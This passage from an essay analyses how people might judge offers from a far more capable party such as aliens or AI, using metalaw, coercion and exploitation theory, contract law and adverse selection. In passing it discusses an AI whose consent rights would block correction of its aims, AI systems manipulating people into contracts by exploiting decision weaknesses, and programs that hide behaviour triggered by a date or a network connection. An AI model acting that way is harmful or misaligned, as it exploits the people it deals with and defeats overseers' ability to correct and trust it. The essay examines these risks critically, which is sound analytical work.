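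Haley's rule would cause less trouble if it only prohibited doing to others what they do not want done to them. The humans could then stay away from the feast, because staying away is not something they do to the ally. Freitas lists a similar proposal, made by Barbra Moskowitz in 1975, that any life form has the right to accept or reject changes that others propose to its way of life, free from duress, temptation or threat. Her rule deals directly with offers. Duress and threats are familiar reasons for setting an agreement aside, but temptation is a stranger one, since every attractive offer tempts its recipient.

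Bohlander also argues that Fasan's rules are unclear and partly contradict one another. The ban on impossible demands is trivial if it covers only physical impossibility, but if it also covers whatever a party finds morally unthinkable, each side could use it to escape any duty it strongly disliked. He adds that the right of self-defence, together with the priority of preserving a race, might justify exterminating another species.

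That last claim is a little unfair to Fasan, who ranks the preservation of one race above the development of another, but not above its preservation. This ranking leaves open what to do when the survival of both is at stake. Bohlander imagines a ship in Earth's orbit that carries an entire nomadic civilisation. In his scenario, humanity faces enslavement or extinction unless it destroys the ship. He asks whether the laws of war, which people developed for conflicts within one species, would still forbid the attack. Fasan's rules would give humans the right to defend themselves and release them from any duty that amounted to suicide, but the travellers could claim the same.

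Two civilisations that read a rule differently would have no equivalent of the courts that often settle such disputes on Earth, so they would have to compromise or fight. Bohlander points out that metalaw contains no guidance on how to compromise. A court would help only if both sides accepted its authority, which a much stronger party has little reason to do.

His more general objection is that everyone who has written about metalaw is human and has studied only human societies. If Kant, Haley and Fasan all find a principle obvious, that may be because it holds for every rational being, or only because all three were human. People cannot tell which until they meet a non-human intelligence. The same problem applies to the theories that followed Fasan's, including those that predict altruism in advanced civilisations.

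Bohlander also objects that metalaw ignores power. In his view, relations between states always come down to power politics, and a side that cannot back up its position has little chance of influencing a negotiation. This is a reason to doubt that a stronger party would obey the rules, but it does not affect whether the rules are right. His own account of international law is more hopeful, since he notes that states create it by treaty and practice and can then be bound by it. But states usually have to deal with one another again and can do one another some harm. A civilisation with nothing to fear from humans would be in the position of Hume's stronger party, which can ignore the rules without consequences.

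The best defence of metalaw is that it can be useful even if no alien ever accepts it. Bohlander concedes this, and thinks that work on metalaw can clarify the moral position from which humans would begin a conversation with another civilisation. He suggests human rights law as a guide, which he says writers on metalaw have neglected. Humans could use Fasan's list to question the other side, for example about whether it accepts that humans may refuse and whether it will repair any damage it causes. A refusal to rule out harm would be much more informative than a promise not to do harm. Humans could also find out where they disagree among themselves before negotiations begin.

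### Applying metalaw to AI

Haley and Fasan were thinking of life on other planets. *The basic rules for coexistence* (Muzyka, 2020) explores whether their principles, known as metalaw, could also govern relations between humans and AGI. Muzyka observed that most proposals for regulating AI dealt with the liability of its producers or owners, but he considers AGI systems that the law no longer treats as property. Metalaw suits that situation in one respect, because Haley and Fasan designed it for parties that do not own each other.

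In other respects, metalaw fits machines poorly. Korbitz (2010), in *The limits of Metalaw and the need for further elaboration*, warned that its basic concepts come from biology. It was designed for beings that are sentient, free and mortal, and a machine might be intelligent without being any of these. Korbitz was writing about alien machines, which many now think humanity will probably encounter before living aliens, but his warning applies equally to machines built on Earth.

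Several of Fasan's rules are hard to interpret for an AI. If a program runs in ten thousand copies, it is unclear whether deleting one harms a "race", or how many deletions would bring the race close to extinction. Living space might mean computer chips and electricity, which humans also want. Self-determination raises the most serious problem, because if engineers needed an AI's consent to retrain it, they might be unable to correct a mistake in its aims.

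Haley's rule has a different weakness when applied to AI, because the makers of an AI shape what it wants, whereas nobody on Earth would have chosen what extraterrestrials want. A company could train a system to want nothing except work and then truthfully claim to treat it as it wishes to be treated. If the training went wrong and the system wanted control of every data centre on Earth, the rule would require people to hand them over.

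### The cosmic host

Metalaw was derived from human reasoning, in the hope that other intelligent beings would agree with the results. Bostrom, in a draft paper in outline form, starts instead from the "cosmic host", his term for whatever being or beings have the preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale of existence.

Bostrom begins his argument by claiming that a host probably exists, and he suggests several ways this could be true. The universe may be infinite, or so large that it almost certainly contains very advanced civilisations. Our world may be a computer simulation, in which case someone is running it. There may be a god or gods. Humans may also build a superintelligence that later becomes part of a host.

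The host may not directly control every region. Some regions may be too far away for any of its members to reach, and it may choose not to interfere in others, as some believers think God does to leave room for free will. The host could still care about what happens in these regions, and Bostrom argues that it could influence them indirectly through prediction. Suppose a distant civilisation can never reach Earth but can predict how humans will behave, and humans care about the welfare of beings in its region. The civilisation could decide to treat those beings well only if it predicts that humans respect its norms. Humans who worked this out would have a reason to respect the norms, even if they had never communicated with the civilisation.

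The members of the host may also share norms. Advanced minds might want similar things as they develop, or they might want different things and still find ways to cooperate. Bostrom allows that they might instead be in conflict, with no common norms.

He thinks that if such norms exist, humans would have both prudential and moral reasons to respect them. The prudential reason is that the host may treat humans, or things they care about, according to how humans behave. He offers three possible moral grounds. Cosmic norms, or an idealised version of them, might be part of what morality consists of. Ordinary reasons for deferring to others might also apply. For example, if everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment has asked to keep the window open, a passenger may have reason to leave it open even if he is strong enough to close it. And if moral truths exist independently of what anyone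 wants, the members of the host may know them better than humans do, since they know more about nearly everything else.

Bostrom concludes that humans should design any superintelligence they build to be a good cosmic citizen, one that respects the host's norms, cooperates widely and does not insist on getting its own way. Humans should not even insist on their own idea of a fair vote. The host might give each civilisation one vote, or give more votes to older or more powerful ones. He also suggests that the host may want humanity to build superintelligence and may dislike delays that make it much more likely that humanity never does.

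The argument has many steps, and Bostrom says of most of them only that they may be true. If it needed five steps and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a probability of about one in three. That could still be high enough to matter, since people take precautions against much smaller risks, although in those cases they usually know which precautions to take.

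Bostrom acknowledges that nobody knows what the host's norms require. He suggests imagining how a disinterested observer, or a species with a different evolutionary history, would see a moral question, and keeping options open until humanity knows more. This is good advice whether or not a host exists, but it doesn't reveal what the host thinks, since any guess comes from the same human minds whose reliability he questions. The passenger on the train, by contrast, knows what the others want because they have told him.

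Norms among the powerful would also probably not deserve respect from the weak. In 1884 and 1885 the European powers met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, without any African government taking part. Those rules helped keep the peace among the Europeans, but they gave Africans no moral reason to give up their land. A cosmic agreement might similarly divide the regions where weaker civilisations live. Complying might then be prudent for humans, as it would be with any threat they could not resist.

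The host's knowledge of other subjects does not show that it understands morality either, any more than a working reactor design would show that its designer is wise. If its members came to dominate by expanding faster and more ruthlessly than their rivals, membership of the host would be a reason to distrust their moral judgement.

*God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024), a reply to Bostrom's paper, treats the host as something that functions as God, and holds that it is incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. If the comparison is sound, people could agree that the host exists and still disagree about its norms, as people who believe in God have disagreed for thousands of years about what God commands. Plato asked whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love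 it. If the host's norms permitted cruelty to weaker beings, few people would conclude that such cruelty was right. Bostrom could answer that only idealised norms count, but people would then need a way to tell better norms from worse ones without relying on what the host has agreed.

A stronger party might tell humans that its terms merely follow rules all advanced civilisations accept. Humans would probably be unable to ask the other civilisations, so they would have to treat this claim, like a claim to higher moral status, as unproven until they get reasons they can check.

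## Offers, threats and exploitation

If people cannot rely on rules that both sides accept, they have to judge a stronger party's proposal by how it would affect them. They would first need to know whether it is an offer or a threat, since a threat can be worded just as politely. Even a genuine offer may treat them unfairly, though they gain from it.

### Telling an offer from a threat

A robber who says "your money or your life" is making a threat. A drug company that puts the same choice to a patient who will die without its medicine might be making a life-saving offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* uses this pair to show that wording alone doesn't determine whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. We have to compare the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline, which here means what would have happened without the proposal. Someone who refuses the robber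 dies instead of walking home, so the robber is making a threat. A patient who refuses the drug company is only as ill as before, so the company is making an offer.

A "throffer" combines an offer with a threat, so the recipient ends up above the baseline by agreeing and below it by refusing. The reactor offer would become a throffer if the entity added that it would shut down the power stations of anyone who refused. Under this test, a throffer is a threat, however attractive the rest of the deal, because refusing it makes the recipient worse off.

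Most modern work on the subject starts from a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick took the baseline to be the normal and expected course of events, but "expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. The two usually agree, but they differ in his best-known example, which Kiener quotes in *Coercion*. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. One day he says that he will skip the next beating if the slave performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because refusing only brings the usual beating, but it is a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner should not be beating the slave, or owning him, at all.

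Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would rather live in a world where nobody beats him, so the owner is threatening him. In other cases the recipient prefers the predicted baseline. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) recounts Nozick's case of a dealer who has always sold an addict his dose for $20 and now demands a disagreeable task as well. Morality may require the dealer to sell him nothing, but the addict would rather go on buying at the old price, so the new demand is a threat.

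However, preferences alone can't determine whether something is a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that customers would like free electricity. Judged by that preference, any company that cuts off people who don't pay is threatening them. People might similarly want an advanced civilisation to give them everything it knows, but its silence would not be a threat.

### Offers that coerce

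Nozick's account implies that only threats coerce, but Zimmerman argues that offers can too. Writing about wages, he wanted to say when an employer coerces workers without first deciding who has a right to what, because socialists and free-market liberals disagree about that. He also thinks that coercion is wrong because it takes away freedom, which a broken obligation does not explain. He therefore accepts that the slave owner is making an offer, but holds that it can still be coercive. An offer coerces only if the recipient would much prefer some other feasible starting position and the proposer is actively keeping the recipient out of it. The slave would much rather be free, and the owner stops him from leaving.

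Zimmerman illustrates this with two factory owners on an island. One of them kidnaps a man from the mainland, abandons him on the beach and plans to offer him a terrible job as the alternative to starving. The other owner had no part in the kidnapping but finds the man and offers him an equally bad job. Either job is better for the man than starving. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit him but only the kidnapper coerces him. Similarly, a trader who quietly buys up all the penicillin and charges the sick an outrageous price coerces them. If an accident destroyed everyone else's penicillin, a trader who charged the same price would exploit the sick but not coerce them.

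It is hard to say what counts as keeping someone out of a better position. An encyclopedia entry with the same title as Zimmerman's article reports an objection from Lawrence Alexander. Workers would much prefer that their employers give them all their capital, so employers who keep it "prevent" a better position, and nearly every wage offer becomes coercive. Zimmerman's article contains a partial answer, because it distinguishes preventing from merely not giving. If a proposer has only declined to give something, the alternative can be unfeasible because the proposer would lose too much by giving it. But he leaves some cases open, such as the Ohio steelworkers who tried to buy their closing plant and could not raise the capital. A civilisation that keeps its physics to itself is presumably just not giving, whereas jamming radio signals so that people can't hear from its competitors would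 be preventing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this dispute may be mostly about wording, since we could equally say that the kidnapping coerces the man and the job offer exploits the result. Either way, people who receive an attractive offer have reason to investigate how they came to need it.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that an offer could be coercive even if the person making it didn't create the need. In his example, a millionaire offers to pay for an operation that will save a woman's child if she becomes his mistress. He didn't cause the illness, and he will do nothing if she refuses. According to *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), a lecture handout on Feinberg's work, Feinberg judged that the offer coerces her, because every alternative is unacceptable, but also makes her freer, because before it the child was certain to die. Feinberg measured the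 pressure on her by how much worse refusing would be for her than complying.

Offering a cure for cancer for one dollar would put enormous pressure on patients but wrong nobody, yet Feinberg's account may seem to imply that any offer this good coerces. Feinberg could answer that coercion forces a choice between two evils and that paying a dollar isn't much of an evil. But then whether an offer coerces depends on how bad the demand is as well as how strong the pressure is.

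Feinberg's treatment of consent is more useful. He held that the same consent can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. The mother's consent means the millionaire is not guilty of rape, but he could not sue her for breaking the agreement. People might likewise be right to accept a stronger party's offer in an emergency without being fully bound by it afterwards.

Other philosophers look at the proposer's power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Joan McGregor's view that a bargain is coercive if the weaker side depends on the stronger, and the stronger can influence whether the weaker suffers some serious evil and takes advantage of this. How the weaker side became dependent makes no difference. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* adds that a man with a gun and a child with a water pistol can make the same demand, and both may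 expect it to work, but only the man can coerce anyone. People might hear an unintended threat in a proposal from a far more capable intelligence because they know what it could do to them. The intelligence could help by stating what it would do if they refused, although they would still have to decide whether to believe it.

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the standard work on coercion, did not think one baseline was right for every purpose. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), another lecture handout, sets out his three tests. The statistical test uses what would predictably happen without the proposer. The moral test uses what the recipient has a right to, and the phenomenological test uses how the proposal looks to the recipient. Suppose that someone finds a drowning man and demands $10,000 to save him. Let *N* be the man's welfare if there is no rescue, *X* his welfare if he pays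 and lives, and *M* his welfare if the rescuer does what morality requires. If morality requires a free rescue, then

*N* < *X* < *M*.

The proposal is an offer compared with *N* and a threat compared with *M*. The drowning man should compare *X* with *N* when he decides whether to pay, because *N* is what he will get if he refuses. He should compare *X* with *M* when he decides whether the rescuer has wronged him and whether he may later ask for his money back.

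### When both sides gain

Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, which can still leave them better off. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a seller meets a hiker lost in the desert and charges her $1,000 for a bottle of water. She is better off buying it, because she would otherwise die, but most people think the seller exploits her.

Explaining why the price is unfair is hard, because the seller may get only a small share of the total gain. If the hiker values her life at $1 million and the water cost the seller almost nothing, she gets 99.9% of the gain and he gets 0.1%. If exploitation meant taking too much of the gain, she would be exploiting him. Wertheimer proposed comparing the price with what the water would fetch in a competitive market where neither side was ignorant or under special pressure. In the seventeenth century, John Locke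 similarly thought it unjust to charge a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100.

Reactor designs from a superior intelligence have no usual price because only one seller has them. In a competitive market, though, sellers would undercut one another until the price was close to their costs, and sending an existing design costs very little. A high price would therefore look unfair by Wertheimer's standard, unless the seller had to recover the cost of its research.

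Other theories define exploitation by more than the price. Ruth Sample argues that exploiters treat another person's unmet basic needs as a chance for profit, when they should treat those needs as a reason to help. Hillel Steiner holds that exploitation requires an earlier injustice that has weakened the victim's position. Robert Goodin disagrees, because he thinks we must protect vulnerable people however they became vulnerable.

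All these theories face a puzzle. Suppose that after a hurricane one man drives to the coast and sells generators at three times the normal price, while his neighbour stays at home. Many people blame the seller and not the neighbour, although only the seller has helped anyone, and his customers are glad he came. According to the nonworseness claim, this reaction is a mistake. If someone has a right not to deal with another person, dealing with them can't be morally worse than not dealing, provided that both gain, both consent and nobody else suffers. In *The Paradox of Exploitation*, Ferguson points out that three plausible beliefs conflict: that exploitation is impermissible, that a deal which benefits both sides is morally better than no deal, and that permissible dealings are better than impermissible ones.

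People who accept the nonworseness claim can conclude either that the seller is less blameworthy than he seems or that the neighbour is more so. If the neighbour should have helped too, neither had a right to do nothing, and the puzzle disappears. But this second conclusion makes morality very demanding, since nearly everyone stays at home during nearly every disaster.

Most philosophers who write on exploitation doubt the nonworseness claim, which holds that a deal that benefits both sides and has their consent can't be morally worse than no deal. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* defends the "Reasonable View" that an employer can wrongfully exploit workers even when both sides consent and gain, but that third parties should not put a stop to such jobs. One way to explain the employer's wrong is to treat fairness as a conditional duty. Nobody has to have children, but those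 who do must look after them, and we don't excuse neglectful parents because their children are glad to exist. Similarly, perhaps nobody has to trade with a person in need, but anyone who does must trade fairly.

In *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Muñoz compares exploitation with giving to a wasteful charity. Donors may be free to give nothing, yet it seems wrong to give to a wasteful charity when the same money could do far more good elsewhere. Muñoz proposes a single answer to both puzzles, while Joe Horton thinks they need separate ones. The cases differ in at least one important way, since choosing the better charity costs the donor nothing extra, while charging a fair price costs the seller some of his profit. The seller can therefore say that he is avoiding a cost, just as his neighbour is.

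In *The Exploitation Problem*, Horton (2019) asks whether we should then leave people to suffer rather than exploit them. This would be a strange result for a theory meant to protect them, but he thinks avoiding it seems to require a counterintuitively demanding view. We can soften the result by separating two judgements that the nonworseness claim treats as one. The exploiter deserves criticism because he could have offered a fair deal and didn't. It doesn't follow that anyone should wish he had stayed away, or that a third party should stop the sale.

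*Exploiting disadvantage as causing harm* (2019) argues that exploitation can itself be a kind of harm. Even a victim who gains from a deal can be harmed by it, if we compare her position with the one she would have had under a fair deal. The argument then needs a reason for choosing that baseline, and a defender of the nonworseness claim will say that the hiker was never entitled to any deal. Valdman (2009), in *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation*, denies that harm, coercion or a duty to rescue can fully explain why exploitation is wrong.

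The conditional duty seems to me the most plausible of these answers, but it concerns how the stronger party should behave.

A rule against accepting unfair deals could leave the weaker party worse off. Such a rule makes sense mainly when the other side wants the deal badly enough to improve its terms. If the law forbids a lone rescuer from charging a fortune, he may settle for a reasonable fee, but a trader with other customers may leave.

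### Three versions of the reactor offer

Suppose the giver had nothing to do with humanity's energy problem. People who refuse keep the power supply they already have, so this is a real offer. It isn't coercive in Zimmerman's sense unless the giver also blocks their other options, for example by sabotaging human reactor research. Steiner would say the offer can't be exploitative either, since no injustice has weakened their position, but Goodin would call it exploitative if the giver uses their need to obtain an excessive price. People would struggle to tell whether it was excessive, because they can't read the program.

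Now suppose the giver caused the problem by disabling power stations the year before. If we take the blackout as the baseline, the proposal is still an offer, and people may have to accept it. But the giver is in the same position as the kidnapper on the island. It owes people their electricity back and has no right to demand anything in return for repairing its own damage.

The case is less clear if the giver caused the shortage without meaning to, as an AI might if its computers used up the available electricity. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who bring a serious charge and then offer to accept a guilty plea to a lesser one. One believes he can prove the serious charge. The other knows his case is weak and brings the charge to frighten the defendant into a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second prosecutor coerces the defendant, although he isn't sure that intention always matters. By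 that reasoning, the AI would not be coercing anyone, but it could still owe compensation.

In the last version, the giver did not cause the problem and could solve it without loss to itself, but it charges for doing so. This resembles demanding $10,000 from the drowning man. If the giver owes people the designs, charging for them is a threat by Wertheimer's moral test. If it owes them nothing, it may set a price, and people can at most call that price unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* raises the same doubt about the drowning man, since it is not obvious that refusing an easy rescue violates anyone's rights.

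Humans disagree about whether people have a duty to help strangers. English law generally doesn't require a stranger to rescue someone who is drowning, while French and German law punish people who fail to help in an emergency when they could do so safely. The moral argument for a duty is strongest when the need is great and helping takes little effort or risk. Greater ability reduces the effort and risk, so a superior intelligence would, if anything, have a stronger duty than a human bystander.

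This argument is stronger for giving people what they urgently need, such as power for hospitals and clean water, than for giving them unlimited cheap energy. The giver might also have good reason to hold back if the designs could help people build weapons. It could then fairly attach a safety condition. A program that only stopped people from misusing the reactors would be a precaution rather than something demanded in exchange for the designs, but people would want evidence that this was all it did.

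If the giver would really withhold the designs after a refusal, people have to compare the deal with life without the designs, even if the giver clearly has a duty to help. That duty would give people grounds to ask for better terms and to reopen the agreement later.

### What contract law does for the weaker side

Human courts have long dealt with bargains between unequal parties. The details vary by country, but common-law systems such as those of England and the United States use four main protections.

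| Protection | What triggers it | What a court can do |
|---|---|---|
| Duress | Illegitimate pressure induces someone to agree, typically when they have no reasonable alternative | Let the victim cancel the contract and recover what they handed over |
| Undue influence | Someone abuses their influence over a person who trusts or depends on them | Let the victim cancel the contract or gift |
| Unconscionability | The terms are grossly one-sided, and the stronger side took advantage of the other's need, ignorance or lack of choice | Refuse to enforce all or part of the contract, or set it aside |
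| Fiduciary duty | Someone who has undertaken to act for another, such as a trustee, puts their own interests first or profits without informed consent | Cancel the transaction, award compensation or make the wrongdoer give up the profit |

Duress includes some economic pressure, such as a supplier's threat to break a contract when the buyer has no time to find another source. But a party may usually demand a high price and refuse to deal for less. Duress would therefore apply much better to the giver that disabled the power stations than to the giver that only charged for its designs.

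Maritime law is more generous to people in danger. During a storm, the master of the *Port Caledonia* promised a tug £1,000 because the tug's master would not throw him a rope for less. In 1903 an English court set the agreement aside and awarded the tug £200. The court thus treated a rescue at a reasonable price as the proper baseline, which is a possible middle position for the reactor offer too.

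The legal doctrines of undue influence and fiduciary duty protect people who place their trust in others. If a client makes a large gift to her solicitor, an English court presumes undue influence, and the solicitor has to show that the client acted freely. These rules suit an AI adviser that people have relied on for years, especially if it recommends a deal that would benefit it or its owner. They are less suited to an unknown civilisation, because it has never undertaken to look after anyone's interests.

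An AI might also get people to sign contracts by finding and using weaknesses in how they make decisions, without threatening them, lying to them or winning their trust. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain kinds of manipulation by AI, but it does not apply in England and Wales, and people may sign such contracts even where a ban exists. In *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques*, Faraoni therefore asks whether these contracts are valid under English law, considering consumer and data protection legislation and the doctrines on defective consent.

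The older doctrines leave a gap here. Suppose a system learns that a customer agrees to almost anything late at night, and waits until then to propose a contract at the market price. It has made no threat, so duress does not apply, and the terms are too ordinary to be unconscionable. The customer would have to persuade a court that the system had exercised undue influence over her, even though she had never placed trust in it. A much more capable intelligence could find weaknesses that its targets did not know they had, which would make the influence still harder to prove.

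Each of these protections depends on a court that can bind the stronger side. An English court can make a company that runs an AI system repay its customers, because it can reach the company's bank accounts and offices. If the other party were a civilisation 1,000 light years away, the court could declare the reactor agreement void and order people on Earth to stop running the program. It could not make the civilisation undo any harm the program had already done.

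## Judging an offer from a party that knows far more

People would have to judge a distant civilisation's offer before accepting it, since no court could undo a bad bargain. When the other side knows much more, its offer is itself evidence about what people would be getting, because it has already made a better estimate of what the thing is worth and still wants the deal. It would therefore work badly for people to compare only their own estimate with what they would have to give in return.

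### The company problem

Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, studied how people negotiate with a party that knows more than they do. In their best-known puzzle, which Thaler (1988) quotes in *The Winner's Curse*, a buyer wants to take over a company. Each share is worth *v* dollars to the present owner, and every value of *v* from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The buyer would run the company better, so a share is worth 1.5*v* to the buyer. Only the owner knows *v*. The buyer names one price, and the owner accepts it if it is at least *v*.

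Most people reason that a share is worth 50 to the owner on average, and therefore 75 to the buyer, so a bid of 60 should earn about 15. But the owner accepts 60 only if *v* is 60 or less. The shares that change hands at that price are worth 30 to the owner on average, and 45 to the buyer, who has paid 60 and loses 15. For any bid *B* that the owner accepts, the buyer's average result is

1.5 × *B*/2 − *B* = −*B*/4.

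The best bid is therefore zero, even though the company is almost certain to be worth more to the buyer than to the owner.

Over 90% of the people who tried the puzzle bid something, and most bid between 50 and 75. Bids were only a little lower when people played for real money. In a later study that Thaler describes, 69 business students played 20 rounds for money and saw the result after each one. Only five learned to bid a dollar or less, and the average bid of the others rose towards the end.

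*The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (2009) tested whether people overbid because they misjudge the owner. It removed the owner, so that players faced the same odds without having to predict anyone's behaviour. They still bid too much, which suggests that the hard part is working out what must be true if a bid succeeds. These players also had a full description of the rules and the odds, which people who received an offer from a superior intelligence would not have.

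### Adverse selection and the no-trade theorem

The company problem is a case of adverse selection, in which a better-informed party tends to propose or accept mainly the deals that favour it. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how this can destroy a market. The owners of used cars know whether theirs are good or bad, but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of the best cars, who keep them. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars keep theirs too. In Akerlof's example, nobody sells a car at any price, even though buyers value every car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner.

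Akerlof added that dishonest sellers harm more than their own customers, because they drive honest sellers out of business. An honest intelligence would likewise struggle to get a good offer accepted if people couldn't distinguish it from a dishonest one. Refusing all offers would protect people from every bad bargain, but they would also lose the good ones, which might include cures for diseases that are killing people now.

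Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a more general result known as the no-trade theorem. It concerns traders who have already made every exchange that could benefit them all, and who then each receive some private information. Under the following assumptions, the new information gives them no reason to trade again:

- The starting position is efficient, so no further trade could make one trader better off without making another worse off.
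- None of the traders enjoys risk for its own sake.
- They agree on how to interpret new evidence, even if they started with different opinions.
- When they trade, it is common knowledge that everybody finds the trade acceptable. Each trader knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

Since these traders don't need anything from one another, any new trade between them is only a bet. A trader who finds somebody willing to take the other side learns that this person's information points the other way. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

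Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with two people, here called Ann and Ben, who consider betting a dollar. The odds depend on a hidden number from 1 to 5. The numbers 1 and 4 favour Ann, 2 and 5 favour Ben, and 3 gives them even odds. Ann learns only which of the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} contains the number, while Ben learns only which of {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5} does.

Suppose the number is 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4 and Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, so each sees a two-thirds chance of winning and wants to bet. But Ben would refuse if the number were 1. So if Ann knew only that it was 1 or 2, she could infer from his acceptance that it was 2, and she would refuse. Ann would also refuse if the number were 5. So if Ben knew only that it was 4 or 5, he could infer from her acceptance that it was 4, and he would refuse. Ann can therefore work out that Ben will accept only if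 the number is 3, when the odds are even. If she dislikes risk at all, she will decline.

If Ben ignored what Ann's acceptance implies, he would also bet when the number was 4, and she would win two bets out of three. The party that reasons further can therefore profit from bets that two equally careful parties would never make.

### When the pessimism lifts

Most trade differs from a bet because both sides can gain. A baker who has more bread than she can eat sells some to a hungry customer, and both are better off. The reactor offer also starts from an inefficient position, since people lack designs that the giver could easily copy for them. The no-trade theorem therefore doesn't apply to the offer, though adverse selection still might.

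Small changes to the company problem show what can make a deal safe for the less informed side. The price in each case is 60.

| What changes | Values of *v* at which a sale takes place | Average worth to the buyer | Buyer's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 60 | 45 | −15 |
| A share is worth 3*v* to the buyer | 0 to 60 | 90 | +30 |
| The owner refuses any sale that would harm the buyer | 40 to 60 | 75 | +15 |
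| The buyer can inspect the company before paying | 40 to 60 | 75 | +15 |

The first remedy is a real difference in what the two sides want. That difference has to be large in this example, because the buyer gains only if a share is worth more than twice as much to the buyer as to the owner. The other two remedies, an owner who cares about the buyer and an inspection, are equally good at preventing the sales in which the buyer would lose, where *v* is below 40. An inspection works whatever the owner is like, but the other remedy requires the buyer to know that the owner cares.

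How much the giver gives up also matters. The owner of the company loses whatever he sells, so his willingness to sell suggests that it is worth little. A giver that shares a design still has it afterwards, so its willingness to share is weak evidence about whether the design is any good.

In the reactor offer, people are less sure what they would lose by running the program than what they would gain from the designs. Suppose the designs are worth 60 to humanity, and the loss from running the program is between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. The average loss is 50, which would leave an average net gain of 10. Now suppose that the giver gains whatever humanity loses from the program, and loses 40 by parting with the designs. It will then make the offer only if humanity's loss from the program would be more than 40. Among the cases where the offer is made, that loss averages 70,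 so accepting leaves humanity worse off by 10 on average.

If the giver loses nothing by parting with the designs, it will make the offer however much people lose from the program. People then learn nothing from the offer, and the expected gain of 10 is correct. But this assumes that the giver can't choose the program. If it can, it will choose the one from which people lose 100, since they can't tell the programs apart.

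The calculation also assumes that the giver profits from human losses. If it only wanted some mathematics done, the program might be valuable to it and cost people only electricity. People would therefore want to know why a civilisation that can design such reactors, and can presumably build its own computers, needs Earth's.

A gift with no conditions avoids the question of price, though people would still need to test it.

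### Consequences that nobody can list

These calculations represent the harm from the program as a number between 0 and 100, but people may not know what kinds of harm to consider. Economists use the term "unawareness" for never having thought of a possibility, as opposed to being unsure how likely it is. People who put family photographs on a website in 2000 might have worried that strangers would copy them, but hardly any would have worried that companies would use them to train face-recognition software.

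*Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (Filiz-Ozbay, 2011) models an insurer that knows about dangers its customer has never considered. The insurer chooses which dangers to mention in the policy and can profit by leaving some out. *Partial Awareness* (2018) likewise argues that, in contracts in general, one party may prefer to omit a clause that would alert the other party to a problem.

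An unknown danger is worse than an ordinary risk because people can't take the usual precautions against it. If they know that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, they can demand a lower price, buy insurance or limit how many people cross at once. If they have never thought of a danger, they behave as though its probability were zero. Reading the terms more carefully doesn't help much, because the terms don't mention the danger. The better-informed side also has most reason to leave out whatever would change the other side's mind.

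Suspicion also protects people less when they are unaware of some possibilities. The no-trade theorem relies on each side asking what the other's willingness to trade implies, and nobody can infer a possibility they can't conceive of. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) constructs a case in which two people who start with the same beliefs still make a speculative trade because neither is aware of everything that matters.

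People can at least know that their list is incomplete. In an example from *Partial Awareness*, a buyer knows that quantum computers have some property she would want, but she doesn't know what it is. She can still ask for a quantum computer without naming the property. Humans could similarly demand protection against any kind of harm the program causes, although the two sides might later disagree about what counts as harm.

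Filiz-Ozbay also finds that competition among insurers makes customers more aware of dangers, if the insurers all know about the same ones. An insurer can win customers by pointing out what a rival's policy omits. People who received an offer from one AI system could likewise ask another developer's system to look for omissions. This would help less if the two systems had similar training and overlooked the same things, or if both stood to gain from the deal. An offer from space would probably come from a single sender, with no rival to consult.

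### Checking without trust

Some claims from a more capable source can be accepted without trusting it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read, but it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes further computer checks that also confirmed it.

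Mathematicians had to trust only that the proof checker works and that the statement it checked is the Riemann hypothesis. They didn't need to know whether Claude was honest or what Anthropic wanted. The statement and the core of the checker are both short enough for experts to examine.

This kind of check is possible when an answer is hard to find but easy to verify. It can be extremely hard to work out which two large primes were multiplied to produce a number, but anyone who is given the primes can multiply them and compare the result. A reactor can be partly checked in this way. Its recipients could test its output without trusting its designer, but the test would reveal less about how the reactor behaves after fifty years of use.

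The program in the reactor offer is much harder to check. People could run it on isolated computers for a year and see nothing wrong, but a program can contain an instruction to behave differently after a certain date, or once it has a network connection. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, except for properties that all programs have or none do. Hippke and Learned (2018) concluded that people could never be certain that they had made a complex message from space safe.

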